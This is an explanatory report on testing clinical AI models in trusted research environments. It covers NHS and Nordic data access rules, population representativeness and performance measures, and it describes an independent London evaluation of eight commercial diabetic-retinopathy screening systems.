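# Testing clinical AI before deployment in national health data research environments

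## What are trusted research environments and pre-deployment evaluations?

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing facility where approved users analyse sensitive records, such as medical histories, without downloading them. Researchers log in remotely and can take away only summary results, such as tables and graphs. The NHS in England calls its TREs secure data environments (SDEs). EU law uses the term secure processing environment (SPE) for a TRE that meets the requirements for reusing health data under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), the regulation that sets common rules for using and reusing electronic health data.

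A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before clinicians use it to care for a given group of patients. It needs the records of real patients, preferably many of them and from places where the developer has never worked, and TREs hold such records. In principle, a company could submit a finished model, people with no stake in it could run it on a whole country's records, and only the scores would leave the TRE. National environments in the UK, the Nordic countries and Estonia could host these tests, although most of the evidence so far comes from smaller environments that serve one region or one study.

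### One project, from application to results

Suppose a university team wants to use national records for England to check how well a simple risk score predicts emergency readmission to hospital. The team applies to the Data Access Request Service, which checks the applicants, their research purpose and whether the request is lawful, according to NHS England's *Transparency Notice*. If the application succeeds, a data sharing agreement sets the terms. NHS England, which runs the national secure data environment (SDE), also requires the university to hold a data security accreditation and take responsibility for each person it lets in. NHS England charges enough to recover its costs.

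NHS England then prepares the data. It keeps only what the agreement covers, removes certain sensitive fields and pseudonymises the rest, replacing direct identifiers with codes. Each patient's entries stay linked, but nobody sees a name. Each agreement uses its own codes, so two teams cannot match their patients by comparing codes.

Team members log in through a web browser with two-factor authentication. Each agreement has its own workspace, with no connection to other workspaces or the public internet. NHS England reviews any code package before it enters the workspace and logs every query for audit. A team can bring in a short risk score as a script, but bringing in a large model that its owner wants to keep secret is harder.

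Results can leave the environment only after output checking, a review to make sure that they reveal nothing about individuals. NHS England's user guide *Output your results*, updated in July 2026, requires the team to hide every count below 10 and round larger counts to the nearest 5. Staff review each request within three working days and reject any that breaks the rules. These rules limit what the team can report from an evaluation. For example, if the score missed 7 readmissions in a small ethnic group, the team could not normally report that number.

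Two tables that each identify no one can reveal a person's diagnosis when compared, and the rules guard against this. OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server*, guidance for users of another platform for NHS records, gives an example. One table covers 20 people aged 21 to 30, of whom 8 have heart disease. A second table, for men only, has 19 people in that age band, of whom 7 have heart disease. Subtracting the second table from the first shows that the only woman in the group has heart disease. Under NHS England's rules, both population figures would become 20 and both disease counts would be removed.

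All these controls belong to the Five Safes, a framework that judges data access by its people, projects, settings, data and outputs. It came from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which has long had to let researchers use census records without exposing anyone in them. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020) turned the framework into requirements for health data:

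- **Safe people** have training, sign a binding agreement and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest.
- **Safe projects** pass an assessment of public benefit and appear in a public register.
- **Safe settings** control how users reach the records and what they can do there.
- **Safe data** have had whatever treatment is necessary to manage the risks that the other controls leave.
- **Safe outputs** carry a low risk of identifying anyone once they are outside.

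The Alliance, a group of organisations that hold health data, treats the five as adjustable controls. A custodian might allow more detailed records into a tightly secured workspace than it would send to a university's own computers.

### Why the UK moved away from sending out extracts

Custodians of health data used to share it mainly through "data release", in which they approved a project and then sent the researchers an extract of pseudonymised records. In *Better, broader, safer*, a review for the UK government, Goldacre and Morley (2022) argued that this practice could not safely continue at a larger scale because pseudonymisation protects people poorly. Someone who knows a woman's approximate age, her region and the months in which she had children can often find her record and read everything else in it.

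The risk of re-identification grows with the share of the population a dataset covers. If a snooper finds a unique match in a 5% sample of the population, and knows nothing more, there is only a 5% chance that the match is the right person, since others who fit may be among the missing 95%. If the dataset covers the whole population, the match is certain. Custodians also could not see what happened to extracts after sending them out. More than once, people told the reviewers that "everyone has a secret laptop", meaning an unapproved machine that analysts moved patient-level data to because the official one was too restrictive.

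Public distrust had already halted two national schemes, the care.data programme of 2013 and a later plan to collect GP records for planning and research. Both would have passed pseudonymised records to outside users. By the end of 2021, about 3 million patients had opted out of sharing their records beyond their own practice.

The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments (TRE) Green Paper* (2021) added practical reasons for not sending copies of data to researchers. Universities faced heavy penalties under data protection law if they failed to secure the records they received, and every extra copy of a large collection of scans or genomes cost money to move and store. Working alternatives also existed by then. The SAIL Databank in Wales, for example, had for 12 years given researchers access to data without letting the data leave its systems.

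Some academics told Goldacre and Morley that the privacy risk was theoretical, and that nobody could point to a medical researcher who had misused health data. The reviewers accepted that this might be true, but replied that few researchers had had access and that nobody audited their laptops as closely as a GP practice's system. Goldacre had a stake in the debate, since his institute at Oxford leads OpenSAFELY, but the narrower point about re-identification rests on arithmetic. The Alliance was milder in its 2020 paper, calling data release neither inappropriate nor necessarily less secure and acknowledging researchers' fears that a locked workspace would slow them down.

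### National, regional and purpose-built environments

Many facilities call themselves TREs. During their review, Goldacre and Morley met people who used the name for little more than a shared folder with access controls. The two reviewers reserved the name for facilities that outsiders can apply to use and that have formal procedures for managing access, releasing results and logging activity. They wanted no more than three national TREs, with smaller local ones where necessary.

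The NHS England SDE is a national environment that holds records from across England and serves many unrelated projects under standard rules. National arrangements are changing with the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which dates from 2025 and is meant to give approved researchers easier access to NHS data. HDRS was still being built in December 2026, according to its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026).

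A regional environment covers one part of a country. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used one that the company Graphnet provides for NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The environment held linked records for 2,125,549 adults, who were on average more deprived than the population of England. A local data access group approved the study and gave the team access to the records for five months.

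Some environments are built for a single study. Researchers and Homerton Healthcare NHS Trust in London built one to compare eight commercial systems for reading eye-screening photographs, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*. The organisers could shape the hardware, the contracts and the data around the test. Their success is good evidence that companies will submit models to such a test and that the setup works, but much weaker evidence about a national environment, whose operators have other users to serve and standing rules on what can be brought in.

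### What there is to test

What a TRE must provide depends on the type of clinical AI being tested. An image reader takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding, such as signs of diabetic eye disease in a retina. Testing it requires the image files, which are large and absent from many record collections. A risk-prediction model uses facts from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, to estimate the probability of a later event. Testing it requires records that run long enough to show whether the event happened.

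Language models take in text and produce text. The system that Normand and colleagues tested received a patient's coded history in chronological order and wrote out any problems with the patient's medicines, along with a proposed remedy. Such answers are harder to mark than a yes or no. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each case more than once.

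Every test also needs a reference standard, the judgement or outcome that the evaluator compares the model's answers with. For a model that reads images, it may be the grade that trained staff gave the same photograph. For a risk model, it is usually what later happened to the patient. Normand and colleagues used an experienced clinician's review of each case.

### From a developer's own test to a clinical trial

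A developer usually starts with internal validation, testing the model on records set aside from the same source as the training data. A good result may only mean that the model has learned patterns specific to one hospital. External validation can reveal this problem because it tests the model on data from people or places not used to build it.

A developer can carry out an external validation itself, choose the hospital and decide whether to publish, so an external validation is not necessarily independent. In an independent evaluation, people with no stake in the model's success design, run and report the test. Studies are often only partly independent. In the Cheshire and Merseyside study, the model came from OpenAI and the clinician who marked its answers had no part in developing the system, but the research team evaluated a system it had configured itself.

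All of these tests can use past records. Silent running needs current patients. A hospital feeds their data to the model as they arrive, keeps the output from the staff, and later compares it with what happened. A clinical trial lets the model affect care. Normand and colleagues describe one in Nairobi, in which clinicians at 15 clinics handled 39,849 patient visits, some with help from a language model and some without. Clinicians with access to the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but patients' reports of their health soon afterwards differed little between the groups. Tests on stored records could not have produced either finding, because both depend on what clinicians did with the model's advice.

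"Pre-deployment" can mean before certification, when a manufacturer still has to show that its product meets the legal requirements for sale. It can also mean before local adoption, when a hospital or screening programme is deciding whether to use a product already on the market. The eight eye-screening systems all had a CE mark, the European sign of conformity, before the London test began, so that test was pre-deployment only in the local sense. A certified product may still perform badly on a population unlike the one in its manufacturer's studies.

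### Measures of performance

Return to the readmission score and suppose, with invented figures, that the team tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were later readmitted.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

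**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were readmitted, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms, and the value would drop to 7%. Accuracy can mislead for a similar reason. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of clinical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

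**Discrimination** is a model's ability to rank people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. If two patients who were readmitted score 0.9 and 0.4, and two who were not score 0.6 and 0.2, the readmitted patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

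**Calibration** is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 200 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 10% will be readmitted. If 40 are, the model understates their risk by half, even if it ranks all patients correctly from lowest to highest risk.

A **confidence interval** shows how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The sensitivity of 80% above, based on 100 readmitted patients, has an interval from about 71% to 87%. With 1,000 readmitted patients, the interval would narrow to between 77% and 82%. Normand and colleagues reported a specificity of 83.1%, with an interval from 72.7% to 90.1%. Their study had 277 patients, but only those without a medication problem counted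 towards the specificity. Intervals are wider still for small ethnic groups or rare diseases, and the size of national collections is the main statistical argument for testing models there.

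## Whom do national health records represent, and whom do they miss?

Evaluators can test a model on several kinds of patient data, and its scores depend partly on which kind they choose. A volunteer cohort contains people who agreed to join a study. A hospital dataset contains people who were ill enough to go to hospital. An enriched test set contains cases that researchers picked, usually with a much higher rate of disease than among patients at a clinic. Population records cover almost everyone a health system serves, including healthy people and people who would never respond to a study invitation.

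NHS data cover nearly 100% of the population of England, according to *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018). Sweden's Total Population Register lists all residents. A personal number links them to hospital records, which fully cover inpatient care from 1987 and include outpatient care from 2001, according to *Quantifying the relative importance of genetics and environment*. But the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which supplies GP records to researchers, can afford to cover at most 35% of people in the UK and aims for a representative sample instead, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*.

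### Volunteers compared with the whole population

UK Biobank is a research collection of health data and biological samples from half a million volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.45% of them joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compared those who joined with those who did not. In the least deprived areas 8.3% of people took part, and in the most deprived 3.1%. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.6% of participants reported cardiovascular disease, against 10.9% in a national survey. At ages 70 to 74, death rates among participants were 46% lower than the national rate for men and 56% lower for women.

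White people made up 94.6% of participants, almost the same as their share of that age group in the 2001 census, but by the 2011 census that share had fallen to 91.3%. Only 236 participants were Bangladeshi.

Fry and colleagues argued that a study can find a true link between, say, smoking and a disease even if its volunteers are not typical. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, checked this by comparing UK Biobank data with census records for people who could have been invited. All 21 associations they examined differed between the two sources, and a few were in opposite directions. For example, older people were more likely to report poor health in the census but slightly less likely to do so in UK Biobank.

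The researchers then gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had rarely volunteered, which removed 87% of the bias on average. Weights that left out the variables under study removed about 69%. Evaluators will often have to leave those variables out, because a census does not record most of a clinical model's inputs. Uneven volunteering also cut the effective sample size to 32% of the original, or about 157,000 people.

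Better recruitment helps, but volunteers are still not a random sample. The Estonian Biobank has enrolled over 20% of the country's adults, according to *Socio-demographic and genetic risk factors for drug adherence and persistence*, but it also depends on who volunteers.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

A sample that is healthier than the population gives misleading predictive values, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The table shows the results of applying a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to 10,000 people.

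| Share with the disease | People with the disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (an enriched test set) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The lower two rows are close to what happens in eye screening. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) assembled data from 202,886 screening visits by people with diabetes to test eight commercial systems in a purpose-built environment in London (*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*). About 12% of the visits showed disease that needed a referral, and 1% showed proliferative retinopathy, the most serious stage.

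The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the model in the table detected cardiovascular disease, its predictive value for men aged 45 to 54 would be 46% in UK Biobank and 69% nationally.

An evaluator can use the formula to calculate a clinic's predictive value from sensitivity and specificity measured on an enriched set only if both stay the same in that clinic, and often they do not. Researchers who assemble an enriched set may pick clear cases and plainly healthy comparisons, leaving out mild disease and poor photographs. The London collection kept difficult images, including some that showed eyelids or hands, and human graders had found 2.8% of the visits ungradable.

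### How many cases each group needs

By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) on either side of the estimate, where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of people tested who have the disease. Halving this margin therefore takes four times as many cases. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 100 cases, 2.5 with 300 and 1.7 with 600.

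Fajtl and colleagues first considered using 100,000 screening visits. They expected these to include 200 to 300 cases of proliferative retinopathy each among white and South Asian patients, but only 100 to 150 among Black patients. The lower ends of the confidence intervals could have differed by up to 5 percentage points between groups. For example, if a system detected 90% of cases in each of two groups, the interval would start at 87.3% for a group with 600 cases and at 82.4% for a group with 100. A serious weakness could go unnoticed in the smaller group.

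The team decided in advance that the lower ends should differ by no more than about 1 point, and doubled the target to 200,000 visits. They expected this to yield about 600 cases each among white and South Asian patients and 300 among Black patients. The final counts were 700 white, 710 South Asian and 397 Black patients.

Checking whether a system works equally well across groups requires comparing their results, even when the estimates for each group are similarly precise. The difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both. If sensitivity is about 95%, with 600 cases in one group and 300 in the other, a gap of less than 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

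The London collection had enough cases in each group, but it did not represent England. White patients made 32% of its visits, while 81% of people in England are white. A random sample of 200,000 visits from the whole country would represent England better but would be worse for testing the AI in each group. If people with diabetes had the same ethnic mix as the census, Black patients would make about 8,400 of those visits. At the rate seen in London, those 8,400 visits would include roughly 100 cases of proliferative retinopathy.

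A complete national collection could meet both needs. The English programme grades about 13 million images a year, or over 2 million visits at London's average of six images per visit. On the same assumptions, one year would supply around 1,000 cases among Black patients. To avoid processing every visit, evaluators could take all the visits from small groups and a random sample from large ones, then weight the results to match the national mix.

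### People who opt out

By November 2024, 5.4% of people registered with a GP in England had opted out of having their records used for research and planning, according to NHS England's *national data opt out*. About 60,000 more opted out over four months in 2026, according to a minister's letter described in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026). A separate opt-out, which stops records from leaving the GP practice, applied to 3.3% of patients in March 2025, according to *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a note by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential.

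Opt-out rates vary by age, sex and area. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) examined the figures for June 2021, when the plan to collect GP records nationally prompted 1.3 million people to opt out. By the end of that month, the rate was 6.4% among people in their thirties and 1.4% among children under 10. It was higher among women than men, and ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. The paper found no clear pattern by deprivation.

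Losing 5% of patients at random would do little damage. In an example by Tazare and colleagues, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer would still have a 78% chance. They were more concerned about bias. If anxiety and a certain cancer each affected a person's decision to opt out, the remaining records could show a link between the two conditions where none existed. Researchers could not measure the distortion without the missing records.

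medConfidential replies that such arguments are always hypothetical. The group points out that England's cancer registry survived the opt-outs its managers had feared, and argues that researchers would have publicised any serious damage to the pandemic datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody can see the records of those who left.

Opt-outs can cause only a limited error in a model's measured sensitivity, though. The error equals the share of cases that are missing, multiplied by the difference in sensitivity between the people included and the people missing. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in the available records but would detect only 50% among people who opted out. If 5.4% of cases are missing, the true sensitivity is about 88%. At Oldham's opt-out rate, it would be about 85%. Opt-outs are therefore unlikely to change a national score much, but they could make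 the score for a hospital or a small ethnic group seriously misleading.

Opt-outs cluster in certain GP practices, which makes the local problem worse. According to *National data opt out programme*, some practices had opt-outs for every patient in 2018, which raises doubts about whether the patients had made the choice themselves. medConfidential attributes a tenth of all GP-level opt-outs to fewer than ten practices. If one of these practices serves most of a small community, that community can be almost absent from the data.

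There is little evidence on how opt-out rates differ by ethnicity. In a survey described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, people from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they had opted out. But self-reports are a poor guide to who has opted out, because women in the same survey were less likely than men to say they had, while official figures show the opposite.

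### Gaps in ethnicity coding

An evaluator also needs to know which group each patient belongs to. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ethnicity was missing in the national NHS England SDE, using GP records for 61.8 million people from 98% of practices. GP records lacked an ethnicity code for 16.7% of these people, and adding hospital records reduced that to 6.1%. Those still without an ethnicity were younger than the rest, were more often male and had fewer illnesses, probably because they had seen doctors less often and so had fewer chances to be asked.

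Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care*, found a similar level of completeness among 25 million patients on the OpenSAFELY platform. Ethnicity was recorded for 78.2% of patients in GP records alone and for 92.5% when hospital data were added. The share of each broad ethnic group was within 2.9 percentage points of its share in the 2021 census, but the relative gaps were large for small groups. Black patients made up 3.0% of those with an ethnicity code in their GP record, compared with 4.2% of people in the census, a shortfall of 29%. For people of mixed ethnicity, the shortfall was 37%. Part of these shortfalls may reflect where the practices are, since the data come only from practices that use one supplier's software.

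Some ethnicity codes are also inconsistent. Among patients whose latest code was "Mixed", 32% had a different ethnicity elsewhere in their GP record, compared with 1% of white patients. GP and hospital codes agreed for 97% of white patients but only 35% of those coded as Mixed.

Errors like these tend to hide differences in performance. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 85% for people of mixed ethnicity and 95% for everyone else. If half of the patients coded as Mixed belong to other groups, the evaluator will measure 90% sensitivity for the Mixed group and see a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 10. Adding more records with the same error rate would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 90%.

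In Nordic registers, researchers can identify most immigrants by citizenship or country of birth, but have more trouble finding the children of immigrants, according to *Sampling migrants in six European countries*. Sweden's register partly solves this by linking most people to their parents. Even so, a parent's birthplace is a rough substitute for ethnicity and a rougher one for skin colour, which matters when testing a model that analyses photographs of skin.

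### Migrants, uninsured people and private patients

Denmark's and Sweden's regular statistical databases omit anyone without a personal identity number, including some recent arrivals, according to *Using population registers for migration and integration research*. Other people stay on the register after leaving the country. Sweden's register captures over 99% of births and deaths, but only 91% to 95% of moves into and out of the country, according to *Swedish multimodal cohort of patients with anxiety or depression*.

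Someone who emigrates without telling the authorities looks, in national health records, like a resident who never falls ill. If a model predicts a heart attack and the person has one abroad, the evaluator will wrongly count the prediction as a false alarm. Such errors particularly distort comparisons between migrants and people born in the country, according to *Using population register data and capture-recapture models to estimate over-coverage in Sweden*. Researchers can look for signs that a person has left. *Childbearing Across Immigrants and Their Descendants in Sweden* searched for periods with no recorded income, unemployment benefits or student allowance.

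GP practices in England had 60.9 million registered patients in June 2021, although the country had only about 57 million people. Many of the extra entries probably belong to people who have moved away or registered twice. The lists can still omit people who have never registered with a GP.

*Data Resource Profile* (Reisberg, Oja and colleagues, 2026) describes EST-Health-30, a national Estonian dataset that researchers use inside a secure processing environment at the University of Tartu. Each organisation that supplied data scrambled its patients' personal codes in the same way and kept those whose scrambled codes met a fixed rule, which selected 30% of people at random. On 1 January 2024 the dataset should have included 30% of residents, but it included 28.9%. Nearly 4% of the people expected were therefore missing, mostly aged 20 to 34. Reisberg, Oja and colleagues attribute this mainly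 to recent immigrants who had no insurance and had not yet used the health system.

About 94% of people in Estonia have state health insurance, but some move in and out of it. In BIG-HEART, a linked dataset covering all 770,323 residents who were 36 or older in 2012, Lõo, Umov and colleagues (2026) put stable coverage closer to 91%. Long waits lead many Estonians to pay for specialist care themselves. Healthcare providers must still send case summaries to the national system, but insurance claims omit care that patients pay for in full. An evaluator who relied on claims alone could count a privately treated patient as healthy and mark a correct prediction of illness as wrong.

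### Do results carry over between countries?

A national test in a Nordic country or Estonia could include nearly every resident and still provide little information about many patients at a London hospital. Estonia is diverse, but its main population groups differ from London's. In BIG-HEART, 65% of people described their nationality as Estonian, 27% as Russian and 3% as Ukrainian. In the London eye-screening collection, 39% of visits were by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients.

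If evaluators know a model's sensitivity in each patient group, they can sometimes estimate its overall sensitivity in a country with a different mix of groups. For example, if sensitivity is 95% in one group and 85% in another, overall sensitivity is 94% when the second group accounts for 10% of cases and 90% when it accounts for half. However, the original test must have included enough cases from each group, which is impossible if a group is absent from the first country. The model must also perform the same way on each group in the new country.

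Results from a diverse population may not hold in Estonia either. The London collection had 700 cases of proliferative retinopathy among white patients, enough for a precise estimate in that group. But a risk model must also be calibrated to local disease rates, and Estonia's death rate from cardiovascular disease is nearly twice the EU average. The notes in EST-Health-30 are in Estonian, so even if a language model scored well on English records, the main uncertainty would still be how well it handles Estonian. EST-Health-30 could not be used to check the eye-screening systems, because it contains radiologists' written reports but no image files.

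## What happened when image-reading systems were tested in secure environments?

The most detailed independent test of image-reading systems took place in north-east London, where eight commercial systems were tested on detecting diabetic eye disease in routine screening photographs, in an environment built for the purpose. Swedish researchers built a comparable platform for mammograms. The NHS tested five models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans, using a cloud environment and a national collection of scans. Researchers in Norway tested AI on more than a million past mammography examinations, but they do not state where the AI processed the images.

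### The job that the London systems would do

Diabetes can cause retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. The English screening programme photographs the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and up to three trained graders assess each set of images. A more senior grader checks every set in which the first grader sees damage, and 10% of the sets that look healthy. Disease is "referable" if it may need attention from a hospital eye service. This covers proliferative retinopathy, moderate-to-severe retinopathy, and mild retinopathy with signs of damage to the macula, the centre of the retina.

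The AI would check each set of photographs before the human graders, who would grade the sets it flagged as they do now and skip the sets it cleared. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They counted a visit as flagged if the system reported any retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed to run on them, because a person would have to look at the images in each case. The reference standard was the final human grade in the worse eye.

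Fajtl and colleagues had to search for companies by hand, since no open register lists certified products of this kind. They found 54 possible suppliers and ruled out 32 that had no CE certification. In all, they invited 25 companies whose systems had a CE mark or were awaiting one. Eighteen expressed interest in the summer of 2022, but only five had confirmed by December. Three more joined by July 2023, making eight. Companies that expected a poor result had reason to decline, so these eight may have better systems than the market as a whole.

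The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems. NEC, one of the eight companies, also supplies the software that the London screening centre uses to store its images. Fajtl and colleagues report that nobody had used the centre's images to develop any system of this type.

### The protocol, step by step

Homerton Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs the screening centre, hosted the TRE. Setting it up meant buying a server, arranging remote access, paying for an independent security assessment and getting approval from the bodies that govern NHS data in the area. Each system then went through eight steps:

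1. The company signed an agreement to use a set of sample images only for testing its software, and to delete them when the study ended.
2. The team sent the company the sample in encrypted form. It held 6,268 images from 1,000 old screening visits, including poor photographs and some that did not show a retina. It came without grades or patient details, and none of these patients appeared in the main collection.
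3. The company packed its software into a container, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The program had to work without an internet connection, read its list of images from a plain table and write its answers to another.
4. The team received the container and signed a confidentiality agreement if the company wanted one.
5. The team ran the software on the sample inside the TRE and reported any faults, which sent the company back to step 3.
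6. The company and the team exchanged their outputs for the sample, to check that the software gave the same answers on both sets of computers. A mismatch also sent the company back to step 3.
7. The company confirmed that its system was correctly installed, and the system joined a queue.
8. The team ran the systems on the main collection one at a time, so that they did not compete for the server.

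Because of the consistency check in step 6, a company cannot later blame a bad score on a faulty installation, and the evaluators know that the program behaves as its maker intended. The check does not prove that the submitted version is the one the company sells.

The companies never saw the human grades. The clinical team exported the grades to a separate location, along with each patient's age, sex, ethnicity and other details, and removed all this information from the images. After each run, only the coded visit numbers and the system's answers left the TRE. Analysts at St George's, University of London, then matched them to the grades. Moorfields Eye Hospital says the companies had no access to the TRE while their software was analysing the images.

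### Delays and running times

The time from invitation to a verified installation ranged from 96 to 460 days. Preparing the software took an average of 121 days, and checking it on the sample took another 101. One system passed the checks in 8 days and another needed 218.

Several companies had built their products to run in the cloud and struggled to make them work offline, which led to repeated rounds of bug fixing. The team also had to devise its own way to pass images to the products and get results back, because no standard existed. Security rules slowed the work by restricting file transfers and requiring all remote access to go through an intermediate server.

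The main collection held about 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits and took up 3 terabytes. The fastest system processed it in 13.5 hours (0.24 seconds per visit) and the slowest in 105 days (45 seconds per visit). The team cut the longest run to 15 days by splitting the images into batches and running several copies of the program at once.

Fajtl and colleagues believe a TRE hosted in the cloud would have avoided many of these problems, and want a standard interface for such systems. A permanent environment could also reuse its server, approvals and file formats for later tests. Each company would still have to adapt its software the first time, and for most systems in London that took longer than the computing.

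### How the eight systems performed

Of the 202,886 visits, 201,438 had complete grades. These included 24,479 with referable disease, and 1,978 of those were proliferative. The table lists the systems by the share of referable disease they detected.

| Company | Referable disease detected | Proliferative retinopathy detected | False positives among people with no retinopathy | Visits still needing a human grader |
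|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| Eyenuk | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| Evolucare | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| Artelus | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA.health | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

A screening programme using NEC's system would miss about 320 of the 24,479 referable cases but would still have to grade almost three-quarters of all visits. With MONA.health's system, it would miss about 3,900 cases and grade fewer than a quarter of visits. Part of the difference comes from where each company set its flagging threshold. Six of the eight systems had a second certified threshold, aimed at more severe disease, which gave fewer false positives but detected less referable disease.

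Eyenuk's system detected more referable disease than EyeCheckup's and raised about half as many false alarms, so thresholds do not explain all the differences between the systems. Only testing both systems on the same images can establish this, because results from separate studies might differ due to the patients or the cameras.

The ranking also depends on which disease matters most. Evolucare's system beat Artelus's on referable disease and on false positives, but it missed 4.2% of proliferative cases, while Artelus's missed 1.3%. Overall sensitivity mostly reflects how well a system detects mild retinopathy with macular damage, which made up 76% of referable cases. The systems detected between 79.5% and 98.3% of these cases.

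Most of the misses had limited consequences. Among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared between 5 and 24 visits that had led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. A programme could also send every patient with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the AI found. With that rule, the systems would have caught between 87% and 99% of referable disease, but the lowest share of visits needing a human grader for any system would have risen from 23% to 35%.

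The main sensitivity figures exclude visits that the human graders marked as ungradable. Those patients also need follow-up, and a system that clears their photographs could delay it. If ungradable visits count as cases the AI should flag, MONA.health's sensitivity falls from 84.2% to 75.2%, while Eyenuk's barely changes, at 97.8%.

### Comparison with human graders

The programme expects its human graders to detect more than 85% of referable disease. Six of the eight systems met that standard, and the other two fell just short.

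Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that all eight systems did at least as well as first-stage human graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. That conclusion depends on how the graders are scored. The graders called 95.8% of proliferative cases referable, and every system flagged at least that share. But a system got credit for reporting any retinopathy, even if it classified the disease as mild. Scored the same way, the graders found 98.4% of proliferative cases, and only NEC, Eyenuk and Artelus did better. The graders found 99.4% of moderate-to-severe cases, and only three systems did better.

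However, the reference standard favours the graders. If the first grader overlooked damage, there was only a one-in-ten chance that a colleague would check the images. Otherwise the mistaken grade became final, and a system that spotted the damage was recorded as giving a false positive. In earlier research, human graders missed 11% of mild retinopathy and 2% to 4% of referable disease. Some of the results counted as false positives are therefore probably correct.

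To check whether the London graders were typical, the researchers looked at eight years of active proliferative retinopathy cases, the most urgent kind, at this centre and another in south-east London. First-stage graders had called 96.3% of them referable at one centre and 96.7% at the other.

Moorfields Eye Hospital announced the results under a headline that called the platform "proven safe for NHS". The paper's conclusion is narrower. It recommends systems that match or exceed human graders on the more serious grades, and it applies to triage in which people still grade whatever the AI flags. The test used stored images, so it could not show how graders would behave once the AI had removed most of the images of healthy eyes from their queue.

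### Differences between patient groups

For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, but the differences reached 7 points for the oldest patients. Human graders also did worse with these patients, probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs.

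"Equitable" is a fair description of those results, but the evidence is weaker for milder disease. Sensitivity for mild retinopathy with macular damage typically varied by less than 5 percentage points between groups, but by up to 16 between age groups. These differences also appear in the totals for referable disease. MONA.health's system detected 90.2% of it in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, while Artelus's system detected 91.0% in white patients and 83.9% in Black patients.

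Differences in the mix of cases explain little of that last gap. Mild retinopathy with macular damage, which is harder to detect, made up 78% of referable cases among Black patients and 70% among white patients. At the Artelus system's average detection rates, that difference would produce a gap of only about 1 point. Errors in the reference standard may contribute, however, because human graders disagree most about mild disease.

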